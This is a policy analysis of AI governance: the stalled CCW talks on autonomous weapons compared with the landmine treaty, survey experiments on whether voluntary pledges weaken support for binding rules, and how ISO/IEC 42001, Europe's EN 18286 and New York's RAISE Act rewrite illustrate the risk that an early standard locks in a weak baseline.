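The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty with five protocols that restrict particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

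In May 1996 the convention's members tightened its rules on landmines but didn't ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, and the United States left after failing to win exceptions. In December, 19 months after the convention's members had agreed to the weaker rules, 122 countries signed the new treaty. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

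The weak outcome of 1996 seems to have helped the landmine campaign by giving supporters a clear reason to seek a ban elsewhere. Failure did not help supporters of a forest treaty in the same way, though they had hoped it would. The landmine campaigners had an easier task because, as Downs pointed out, many of the willing countries could benefit from a ban even if the unwilling ones didn't join.

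That advantage has limits. Russia never joined the treaty, and in 2025 five members that border it (Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states) announced that they were leaving. They did so openly and lawfully, but their decision shows that countries may abandon a ban when they feel threatened by a neighbour outside it, even after decades of membership.

Countries have held talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, under the 1980 convention since 2014. By the autumn of 2026, support for firmer action was broad. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in October. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol. At the convention's review conference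 in November, 98 countries favoured a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended at about four in the morning on 21 November with much less. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the drafts changed. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol became a plan for a "framework protocol", then for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements, and then for an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for a group that campaigns for binding rules, but the news agencies' accounts agree on the main point. Farge reports for Reuters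 in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

Officials were more positive. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, though the UN's disarmament chief acknowledged that it could also be seen less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

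Opponents of a treaty can now point to an official process in Geneva that lasts until 2028, and either Russia or the United States can veto whatever it produces. Supporters have always been free to leave, but they have stayed because the countries with the most advanced weapons take part. Some observers and former military officials now suggest a separate process. If about 100 governments start one soon, the failure in Geneva will have pushed them towards a treaty, as happened with landmines, but if they wait for the 2028 results before deciding, the talks will have delayed them by two years.

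A separate treaty would be less useful for autonomous weapons than for landmines, because members would give up systems that hostile neighbours could keep using against them. Members might still establish a norm that affects what other armies do, but they couldn't count on a direct benefit like the one a country gets from clearing its own minefields.

### What technical work can and can't supply

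The restraint game helps to explain why similar technical efforts had such different results. Let R be what a government gets if both sides hold back, P what it gets if both race, and T what it gets by cheating while the other side holds back. With p again the chance of detecting a breach and w the weight on the next round, holding back is worthwhile when

p × w/(1 − w) × (R − P) ≥ T − R.

Technical cooperation mostly raises p, the chance of detection. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, T = 4), raising p from 25 to 90 percent lowers the weight a government must put on the next round from 67 to 36 percent of the weight it puts on the present one. A drop that large could decide whether two wary governments make a deal.

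But if a government would rather have both sides race than have both hold back, R − P is negative and even certain detection won't persuade it to hold back. Much of the American weapons establishment took this view of nuclear testing in 1963, and Russia may well take the same view of autonomous weapons now. More technical meetings can help persuade such a government only if they change its view of the payoffs, for instance by convincing it that the weapon endangers its owner.

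In one case, technical agreement led directly to political movement. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 issued their report in August, and by the end of October the three nuclear powers had opened talks and suspended their tests. But Eisenhower had proposed the study because he already wanted a ban, and he had set up a new committee of scientists to get advice that was more independent of the weapons laboratories. The experts gave him an argument to use against reluctant colleagues, who soon found counterarguments.

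Early preparation for the test ban took almost nothing away from negotiations, because seismologists rather than diplomats did the work and a treaty wasn't close in 1976. The preparation proved useful only because people kept it going for the 18 years before talks began. A group on AI verification might not have that long, and it would face developers who can change their methods quickly, whereas the way rock carries a shock wave is fixed.

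Governments that reject an agreement often say that nobody could verify it, which is sometimes their real objection and sometimes an excuse. Asking them in advance what level of detection would be good enough is one way to tell. In 1963, the United States had such a level in mind for a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists reached it by the late 1960s, but the United States kept testing until 1992.

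## Whether voluntary measures reduce support for binding ones

We can't know whether pressure for a full nuclear test ban would have lasted after 1963 if the fallout had continued. But researchers can test whether voluntary measures reduce support for binding ones by telling a random part of a survey sample about a voluntary measure and checking whether those people support a law less than the rest do. Most of these experiments are about the environment. Some found large drops in support, others found no change, and a few found increases.

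### Company pledges and industry programmes

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) argues that companies can head off strict laws by adopting modest rules of their own. Its experiments involved voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. Hearing about a modest voluntary programme made all three less inclined to seek much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

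Full participation probably matters because it removes an obvious reason for a law. If 60 percent of companies take part, a law could still cover the other 40 percent, but if all of them do, voters may conclude that the government has nothing left to do, even if the programme requires very little. Some prominent companies have not signed voluntary AI declarations, which should make the declarations less reassuring. Google and Meta, for example, didn't sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Nearly every company would follow a successful international standard, so it would be closer to the case in which support fell most.

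Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, doubted that real pledges have much effect on support for regulation. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to be representative of the US population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others didn't. The researchers also told some that the company supported a proposed deposit scheme for bottles and others that it opposed the scheme, both of which were true in different places. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the scheme. They made Coca-Cola look more moral and credible, but no better at persuading people to share its position.

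The second experiment was designed to make crowding out as likely as possible. It focused on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. All participants saw arguments against regulation. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher, or one-seventh of a standard deviation, among those who read about Walmart than among those who didn't.

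Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample and a drop of less than two points among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information. Each participant answered under more than one condition, so some may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent. But for Walmart, comparing each participant's own answers showed a larger shift (about 5 points) than comparing separate groups did, so a wish to be consistent can't fully explain the weak result for the whole industry.

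Swiss results give less support to the incrementalist view. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people about a proposal to regulate how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Hearing about corporate self-regulation lowered support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

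Making voluntary AI rules more credible could therefore weaken support for binding ones. An empty pledge may do little harm because few people believe it, but an audited certificate could reduce demand for a law because it looks serious. Voters can reasonably want less regulation if a voluntary measure removes half of a risk, but they are mistaken if they think a certificate covers the danger when it covers only a company's paperwork.

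The Swiss proposal went to a referendum in November 2020. According to economiesuisse's *Vote on Responsible Business Initiative* (2020), it won 50.7 percent of the vote but failed because it carried only 8 of the 26 cantons. A weaker law that the government and parliament had prepared as an alternative took effect instead. Economiesuisse, a business federation that welcomed the result, called the rejected proposal a "risky regulatory stand-alone approach" and praised the alternative as internationally aligned. So a business lobby used convergence as an argument against stricter rules. We can't tell from the vote whether the argument changed anyone's mind, but the margin was so narrow that an effect of one or two points could have decided the popular vote.

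### When a painless alternative is available

The largest drops in support come from experiments that offer people a cheaper policy. In one, 201 participants considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. Although this second group could choose both policies, 55 percent of them supported the tax, compared with 70 percent of those offered the tax alone.

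The same researchers ran several variations:

| Variation | Participants | Support for the carbon tax, no nudge beforehand or alongside | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | about 400 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax would cost people | about 400 | 46% | 38% |
| Second repeat, stressing the cost | about 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax, but a nudge about retirement saving | about 400 | 44% | 44% |
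| Question about the nudge asked first | about 410 | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | about 320 | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the pattern across all the experiments is clear. Pooling the experiments on the environment gives an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, about twice the size of the Walmart effect and in the opposite direction.

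The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also isn't limited to climate policy, since support for a higher Social Security tax fell from 59 to 41 percent when a retirement nudge came first.

People who considered the nudge first became less willing to accept the tax, but considering the tax first did not make people less willing to accept the nudge (about 86 percent accepted it). This gives some support to diplomats who would discuss limits on AI before standards, though the stakes are much higher at a summit than in a survey.

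The effect was also easy to remove. In a final experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when the tax came first and 60 percent when the nudge did. Support for the tax was 72 percent when participants were also told that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions, and 73 percent when they were told that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge. A government could apply this by saying plainly, when it announces an AI standard, that the standard puts no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Ministers seldom point out the weaknesses of what they have just agreed, so campaigners would probably have to say it instead.

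### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for crowding out is that people think the problem is already being solved. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in the Walmart experiment. Participants who read about the company were more likely to think the insecticide problem was being fixed, and people who thought so were less supportive of regulation. But those who read about the company were also less likely to expect it to oppose a law, and people who did not expect opposition were more supportive. These effects worked in opposite directions, which would explain why pledges often change overall support so little. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the information but not the beliefs.

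Others suggest that people feel they have done their part. Experiments on household behaviour test this best, because participants make the voluntary effort themselves. climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy* describes work by the political scientist Seth Werfel, who found in 2017 that saving energy at home can reduce support for climate policy when people think they have made enough progress. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy for farming.

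*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy, and does so only under certain conditions, including that the policy's costs appear to fall on individuals rather than industry. A limit on AI development would fall first on a few large companies, and hardly any voters have done voluntary work on AI safety, so this explanation fits the public poorly. It might fit officials who have spent three years negotiating a common testing method, but nobody has tested that.

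People may also be reluctant to burden companies that are cooperating. A proper test would describe two industries that had cut pollution equally, one voluntarily and the other by accident, and measure whether people were less willing to regulate the first. None of the experiments here does that. Coca-Cola's pledges improved its image without reducing support for the bottle scheme, which suggests that goodwill alone isn't enough to weaken support for binding rules.

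The carbon tax experiments rule out the second and third explanations, because no participant had saved energy and no company had promised anything. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that the problem could be solved at little cost. The corrective messages worked, which fits that account.

### When soft measures raise support

Non-binding international rules can also strengthen demand for state action. *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision* examined the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, a set of voluntary norms. It concluded that public awareness of such norms can strengthen democratic pressure on governments to act. The principles are a closer comparison to AI declarations than a household energy bill is, and the finding favours the incrementalists. Unlike a company's pledge, which shows people that somebody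 is already acting, a norm sets out what their government ought to be doing.

The effect of voluntary measures also seems to depend on people's political views. In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) showed some of 2,112 Swiss voters a text about retailers' or car importers' voluntary environmental efforts. People on the left and those most concerned about the environment became less supportive of government intervention, while support among people on the right rose slightly but not significantly. If the same happened with AI, pledges would reassure the people most likely to campaign for a treaty.

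A third group in Kolcava's experiment read the same text followed by an article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were. They rated the effectiveness of the voluntary measures 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had read neither text, but their overall support for regulation hardly differed. Exposing weak pledges may do less to build support for a binding rule than campaigners hope. However, many participants already wanted disposable products regulated, which left little room for support to rise. The accusation was also about the companies' honesty, whereas the successful message in the carbon tax experiment was about how little the measure would achieve.

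Voluntary schemes can also include a route to stronger measures. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of schemes for pesticides or for reducing the carbon footprint of finance. People preferred schemes with openness, monitoring and a trigger for government intervention if the voluntary part failed. An AI agreement could include a similar trigger, such as talks on binding limits if, say, fewer than 90 percent of leading developers had passed outside tests by a fixed date. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting each voluntary step by individuals as part of a larger goal. Both ideas resemble Bodansky and Diringer's advice to declare from the start that a binding framework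 is the aim.

### What is missing on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI pledges, safety institutes or certificates changes support for an AI law or treaty. It wouldn't be difficult to run one. Researchers could divide participants at random into five groups:

1. no information about voluntary measures
2. a description of companies' safety pledges
3. a description of certification against an international AI standard
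4. a description of government institutes that test models by shared methods
5. the certification text, plus a sentence saying that the standard sets no limit on risk

Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 100, their support for a treaty that caps AI development and allows inspections. If support fell in the third group but not in the fifth, the cause would probably be a misunderstanding that governments could correct. If it fell in both, correcting the misunderstanding wouldn't be enough.

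The effects may be small, so the sample has to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people.

The Walmart result implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would therefore take 15.7 × (21/3)², or about 770 people per group and 3,850 in all. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many. Researchers should also question participants again a month later, since an effect that fades within days would matter much less.

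The only evidence so far comes from polls. In US polls from 2026, concern about AI and support for slowing it down were still high after three years of voluntary pledges. Like the French poll on red lines, these results suggest that pledges haven't reassured the public, but they don't show whether support would have been higher without them. A hypothetical rise in support for binding limits from 60 percent in 2023 to 70 percent now could mean that alarming news added 20 points and pledges took away 10, or that the news added 10 and the pledges had no effect.

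The carbon tax results suggest another reason for caution about polls. Most pollsters ask about a strict policy by itself, and the tax was most popular when presented that way. A 70 percent majority for an AI treaty might shrink considerably if the question also offered a voluntary standard, as politicians usually would. Interviewing people just before and just after a pledge became public would be more informative than yearly polls, provided no other big AI story broke that week.

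### From voters to diplomats

Voters rarely hear about the details of rule convergence. In Kolcava's greenwashing experiment, the survey hid the "next" button for 15 seconds to make participants read about companies' efforts, but nothing similar will make voters read a crosswalk between two sets of AI rules. If convergence crowds out binding limits, it probably does so among the officials who work on it. They also face a choice much like the one in the carbon tax experiments, between a painful measure and an easier one on the same subject.

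Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. Of the policy graduates in the table, 54 percent had held a job in which they influenced public policy, yet support for the carbon tax was 17 points lower when the nudge came first. They also rated the nudge slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The officials surveyed by Malhotra and colleagues were open to the same kind of influence.

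But all these people were giving personal opinions about domestic policy, while diplomats follow instructions that depend on what rival governments will accept. If Beijing was going to refuse an AI treaty anyway, an American official could lose all enthusiasm for it without affecting its chances. Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive national elections, so findings about voters are weaker evidence of how they would decide. Kim and colleagues add that their results don't cover private lobbying, or whether pledges persuade activists to pressure companies instead of legislators.

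A better test would survey civil servants who work on AI. Half would judge only a treaty with inspections, and the other half would judge the same treaty alongside a ready-made agreement on shared standards, with the option of recommending both. Both groups would also say how much staff time they would give the treaty, because an official can recommend both measures but work on only one.

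## Whether early AI management standards fix a weak baseline

Two recent cases help test the fear of baseline lock-in, where an early, weak standard persists. In both, lawmakers wanted more than the early text offered. The European Union commissioned its own management standard instead of relying on the international one. New York's legislature passed a strict bill on advanced AI, but the governor then had much of it rewritten to match a milder California law.

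### How a weak standard can win

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how small early events can decide which of two technologies everyone ends up using, an effect economists call path dependence. In the model, each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. People choose one at a time, in random order, and never switch.

Suppose the technologies are a strong and a weak AI standard. Half of the newcomers prefer the strong one. They value it at 10 plus its number of users, and the weak one at 6 plus its number of users. The other half have the opposite preferences. At first, all newcomers choose the standard they prefer. But if the weak standard has 12 users and the strong one has 7, a newcomer who prefers the strong standard chooses the weak one, because it is worth 18 to them and the strong one only 17. Once the weak standard leads by more than 4 users, every newcomer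 chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

With no head start, each standard is equally likely to take over. Every user the weak standard picks up before the contest begins adds 10 percentage points to its chance:

| Weak standard's head start (users) | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

A weak standard with three early users therefore wins four times out of five, even though as many companies prefer the strong standard as the weak one. The payoffs also leave out everyone who doesn't use a standard. People whom a dangerous AI system might harm have no say in the choice, though they would presumably want the strong standard.

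In practice, a standard gains support as more people use it. Auditors train on the text, and companies that hold a certificate don't want to pay for a different audit. Customers write the certificate into contracts. Legislators may cite the standard in a law, and changing it can then take another law. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is already acquiring this kind of support. A Luxembourg government list on the Portail Qualité website includes ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 companion standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Faveri and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for rule-makers. Copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches it, while a new rule might be better but gives companies another text to deal with.

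The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that bad standards survive for long in this way. In 1990 they re-examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that its rival was any better. They argue that inferior standards often get replaced because somebody can profit by organising the switch when a better one offers large gains. For example, a seller can give early users a discount or supply a converter that lets the old and new products work together.

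That objection is good for keyboards but weaker for safety standards. Whoever sells a better keyboard can charge the typists who benefit. Most of the benefit of a stricter AI standard goes to people who never buy it, so nobody can make money by organising the switch, and a government probably has to organise it. Suppose that, in the example, the weak standard has 50 users and the strong one has none. The first company to choose the strong standard gets 10 from it and gives up 56, so a government would have to offer a reward worth more than 46. Access to a large market might be worth that much.

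### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO published the standard on 18 December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and fix what goes wrong. These requirements are sensible, since a company that doesn't know who approved a model would struggle to comply with a binding limit.

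A certificate shows that these processes passed an audit, not that any particular model is safe. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer records the risk, adds safeguards, decides that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance and releases the model. An auditor could object to a missing risk assessment or a release that nobody with authority had approved, but not to the model's ability to help build a weapon, because the standard sets no limit on what a model can do.

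Wasi and colleagues see a similar gap when they compare AI with information security. The older standard ISO 27001 governs how a company manages security, whereas rules for AI must also cover how a product behaves after release. The same model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried before certification. But they also credit ISO 27001 with helping Europe's data protection law work by giving companies a routine for carrying out their legal duties. An early process standard can therefore help a later law work, provided the law sets the limits the standard lacks.

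### Europe's replacement

The AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system that covers the items listed in Article 17. European standards bodies fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have to prove that the company broke the law, rather than the company having to prove that it complied. The choice of standard therefore matters almost as much as the wording of the Act.

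ISO/IEC 42001 looked like the obvious candidate for a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), written a few weeks after ISO published the standard, expected the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to adopt it for this purpose. Their agreements with their international counterparts let them adopt a standard whole. If weak early standards were very hard to dislodge, one would have expected to see it in this case.

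The Commission wanted different standards for the AI Act. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, found that the international standards then under consideration covered the Act's requirements only partially. After ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* concluded that the new standard wasn't aligned with the Act in objectives or approach. International AI standards tend to protect the goals of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The standards also focus on the organisation rather than the product.

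Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 disabled applicants, and the company expects to pay €50,000 in legal claims but would need €200,000 to fix the tool. The risk may be acceptable under the company's own objectives, but it clearly isn't when judged by the harm to applicants. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) settles which measure applies by defining risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It also requires the standards bodies not to build on an international text unless they can make it compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives.

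The committee drafting the standards evidently agreed, and not only about quality management. ETUC (2024), a European Trade Union Confederation newsletter, reports that the committee declined to develop two other key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with the international bodies because of "the specificities of the European context".

The separate quality-management standard carried the name prEN 18286 as a draft and became EN 18286.

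| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 16 October 2024 | The European bodies approve a project for a separate standard |
| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| 31 August 2025 | A second deadline, set in June, passes |
| October 2025 | The draft goes to national members for comment |
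| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard starts to give a presumption of conformity |

The original deadline comes from Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the project's approval date from Genorma's *Artificial intelligence* page, and the last two dates from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Writing the replacement took about 21 months. Companies could rely on it in law after two years, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

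### What the delay cost

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, a delay of a year. The regulation attributes the delays partly to late standards, but also to late guidance and to governments that hadn't set up their national authorities in time.

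Such a delay can have lasting effects. Under the Act, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can generally keep selling that model without certification, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Each month of delay therefore gives companies more time to release systems that escape the requirements. This may be a more important form of lock-in than anything in ISO/IEC 42001.

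Blaming the delay on the earlier standard would be unfair, because the Joint Research Centre says that committee members struggled to agree on what the new standards should cover. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and the first one produced was for quality management, where an international text already existed. That text may have helped, since the Joint Research Centre thought some of its clauses were reusable, but quality management may also be an easier subject than robustness or human oversight.

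CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) also contains an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS concludes from this that most organisations can adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them. The annex made the older standard easier to leave. A mapping makes switching easier in whichever direction a regulator chooses, which is a reason to doubt critics' worry that compatibility work helps to entrench weak rules.

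Adopting the international standard would still have been much faster. A critic of strict standards could say that Europe spent two years improving a text while the duties it supports were delayed further. A defender could reply that companies would otherwise have gained legal protection by following a standard aimed at the wrong risks. Waiting was arguably worth it for hiring tools, but an imperfect standard with a firm legal deadline might be better for a technology that could cause a catastrophe next year.

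### A better standard that still sets no limit

EN 18286 is a stronger text for the Act's purposes, but it is still a management system standard. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards can't prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to define how a company chooses its thresholds and shows that they are appropriate. This gives an auditor more to check than a general instruction to manage risk, but the company still sets many of the thresholds itself.

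The standard also barely addresses the most dangerous models. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems but not the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which have a voluntary code of practice. The new standards would cover a chatbot that sorts job applications, while the underlying model's ability to help with a cyberattack falls mostly under the code. So Europe has shown that it can replace an early AI management standard, but not that it can turn one into a limit on dangerous capabilities.

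EN 18286 may also be harder to replace than ISO/IEC 42001 was. European lawmakers want further standards for products such as medical devices to build on those written for the AI Act. If several sets of product standards refer to EN 18286, changing its main definitions will mean changing theirs too. Who writes the text now will matter for a long time, and Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can capture standards and use them to keep out smaller rivals. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, shows that openness is still a problem after the first standard has come out.

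### New York's rewrite

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. That September, California enacted SB 53, its own law on the most advanced models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it doesn't define what level of risk is too high.

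New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then proposed replacing the RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the Californian text weaker and says legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators accepted the Californian text. She signed the bill in December 2025 in return for promised amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

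| | New York's original bill | California's SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Test for a "large" developer | Spending on computing power | Revenue | Revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
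| New state office with power to write rules | No | No | Yes |

Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* reports a reduction in fines, but the loss of the release ban matters more for binding limits because the ban was the only item in the table that could have stopped a model's release. The law now relies mainly on disclosure and on companies following frameworks they write themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that changing the test for a large developer from spending to revenue also narrowed the law. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars could train one of the world's most capable models before it sells anything. It would count as large under a spending test but not under a revenue test, so it would now avoid the heavier duties. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model might be.

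New York went beyond California in some respects. It kept the 72-hour deadline, and its fines for repeat violations are still higher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the new office, which sits inside the state's financial regulator and can write further rules. The office has not made the law stricter yet, but it could do so without another vote in the legislature if it uses that power ambitiously.

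Officials justified the rewrite partly as a way to align state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes a statement praising the law for building on California's framework and creating "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also mentions concerns about a patchwork of rules for developers that operate nationally. Aligning the two laws addressed that concern, but New York made almost all of the changes, and the most important ones weakened its requirements.

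### Whether California's text caused the weakening

California's SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made alternative, but she might have weakened or vetoed the bill without it. Suppose the original bill has a strictness of 10, the final law 6 and no law 0, and v is the chance of a veto if SB 53 hadn't existed. If the only alternatives were a veto and the original bill, the expected strictness without SB 53 would be 10 × (1 − v). On these assumptions, the final law is stricter than New York could have expected without SB 53 if v is above 40 percent, and weaker if v is below that.

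Both votes in the legislature exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but a veto might still have held. New York's legislature almost never overrides its governor, and some members who supported the bill in June might not have fought for it in December. Hochul could also have demanded lower fines in a text of her own. The close copying of SB 53 suggests that SB 53 affected the wording, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a governor who disliked the original bill would have signed something as strict.

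California's law also allows for future convergence with federal rules. The state's emergency services office may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting AI incidents if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Following that rule satisfies California's reporting duty, and a developer that breaks it violates California's law.

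Europe's 2026 amendments contain a similar safeguard. The Commission can relax some of the AI Act's requirements for products that other European laws already cover, but only if those laws give equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Both clauses let companies avoid duplicate work without letting them choose the weaker rule. However, both depend on officials judging equivalence honestly, and California's clause offers no protection if Congress passes a weaker law that overrides state laws.

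### Ceiling, floor or template

An early standard becomes a ceiling if stricter proposals fail because it already exists. It becomes a floor if later rules keep its requirements and add to them, and a template if lawmakers reuse parts of it and spend time or money replacing the rest.

ISO/IEC 42001 has been a template in Europe, but lawmakers rejected its aims, reused some of its structure and waited two years for the result. California's SB 53 set a minimum for New York's incident reports and may have limited New York's fines and its power to stop a release. Neither case fits Arthur's model closely, because public authorities chose the texts and didn't have to adopt what others had adopted. On this evidence, early AI standards influence later rules considerably but don't lock them in.

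This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both tests came early. The European bodies approved the replacement for ISO/IEC 42001 only ten months after that standard was published, before many companies could have built their business around it. New York rewrote its bill within months of California's law. The same tests could easily turn out differently in 2033, with thousands of certificates and a generation of trained auditors.

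Europe also had an unusual advantage in replacing the international standard. It controls access to a market companies don't want to lose, and it could attach a legal benefit to a standard that had no users. No international body can do this for a limit on dangerous AI. Governments negotiating a treaty would be more like New York, where someone who prefers milder terms can point to an existing text and refuse to sign anything much stricter.

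### What revision clauses could change

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028. That is slow for a technology whose abilities change within months, though it may be frequent enough for office procedures. Under California's SB 53, state officials are to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the legislature still has to act on the advice.

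Faster drafting would help too. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that the European bodies have agreed to exceptional measures that let some AI drafts go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the comment stage. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to speed up the whole system and give smaller companies more say. Wasi and colleagues suggest splitting standards into versioned modules, so that a committee can replace an outdated test without reopening the rest.

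Switching standards would be cheaper if the change were timed to when certificates expire. In the earlier example, a company that likes the strong standard gains 4 if all 50 users of the weak one switch together. If a new audit costs 7, the company would rather not switch. But if its old certificate is about to expire and renewing it would cost 5 anyway, switching costs only 2 more, which is less than the gain of 4. Certificates for management standards normally last three years, so these opportunities arise fairly often.

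But a revision can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. The European regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, but it replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support such understanding. A clause that only orders a review in three years gives both supporters and opponents of strict rules another chance to change them.

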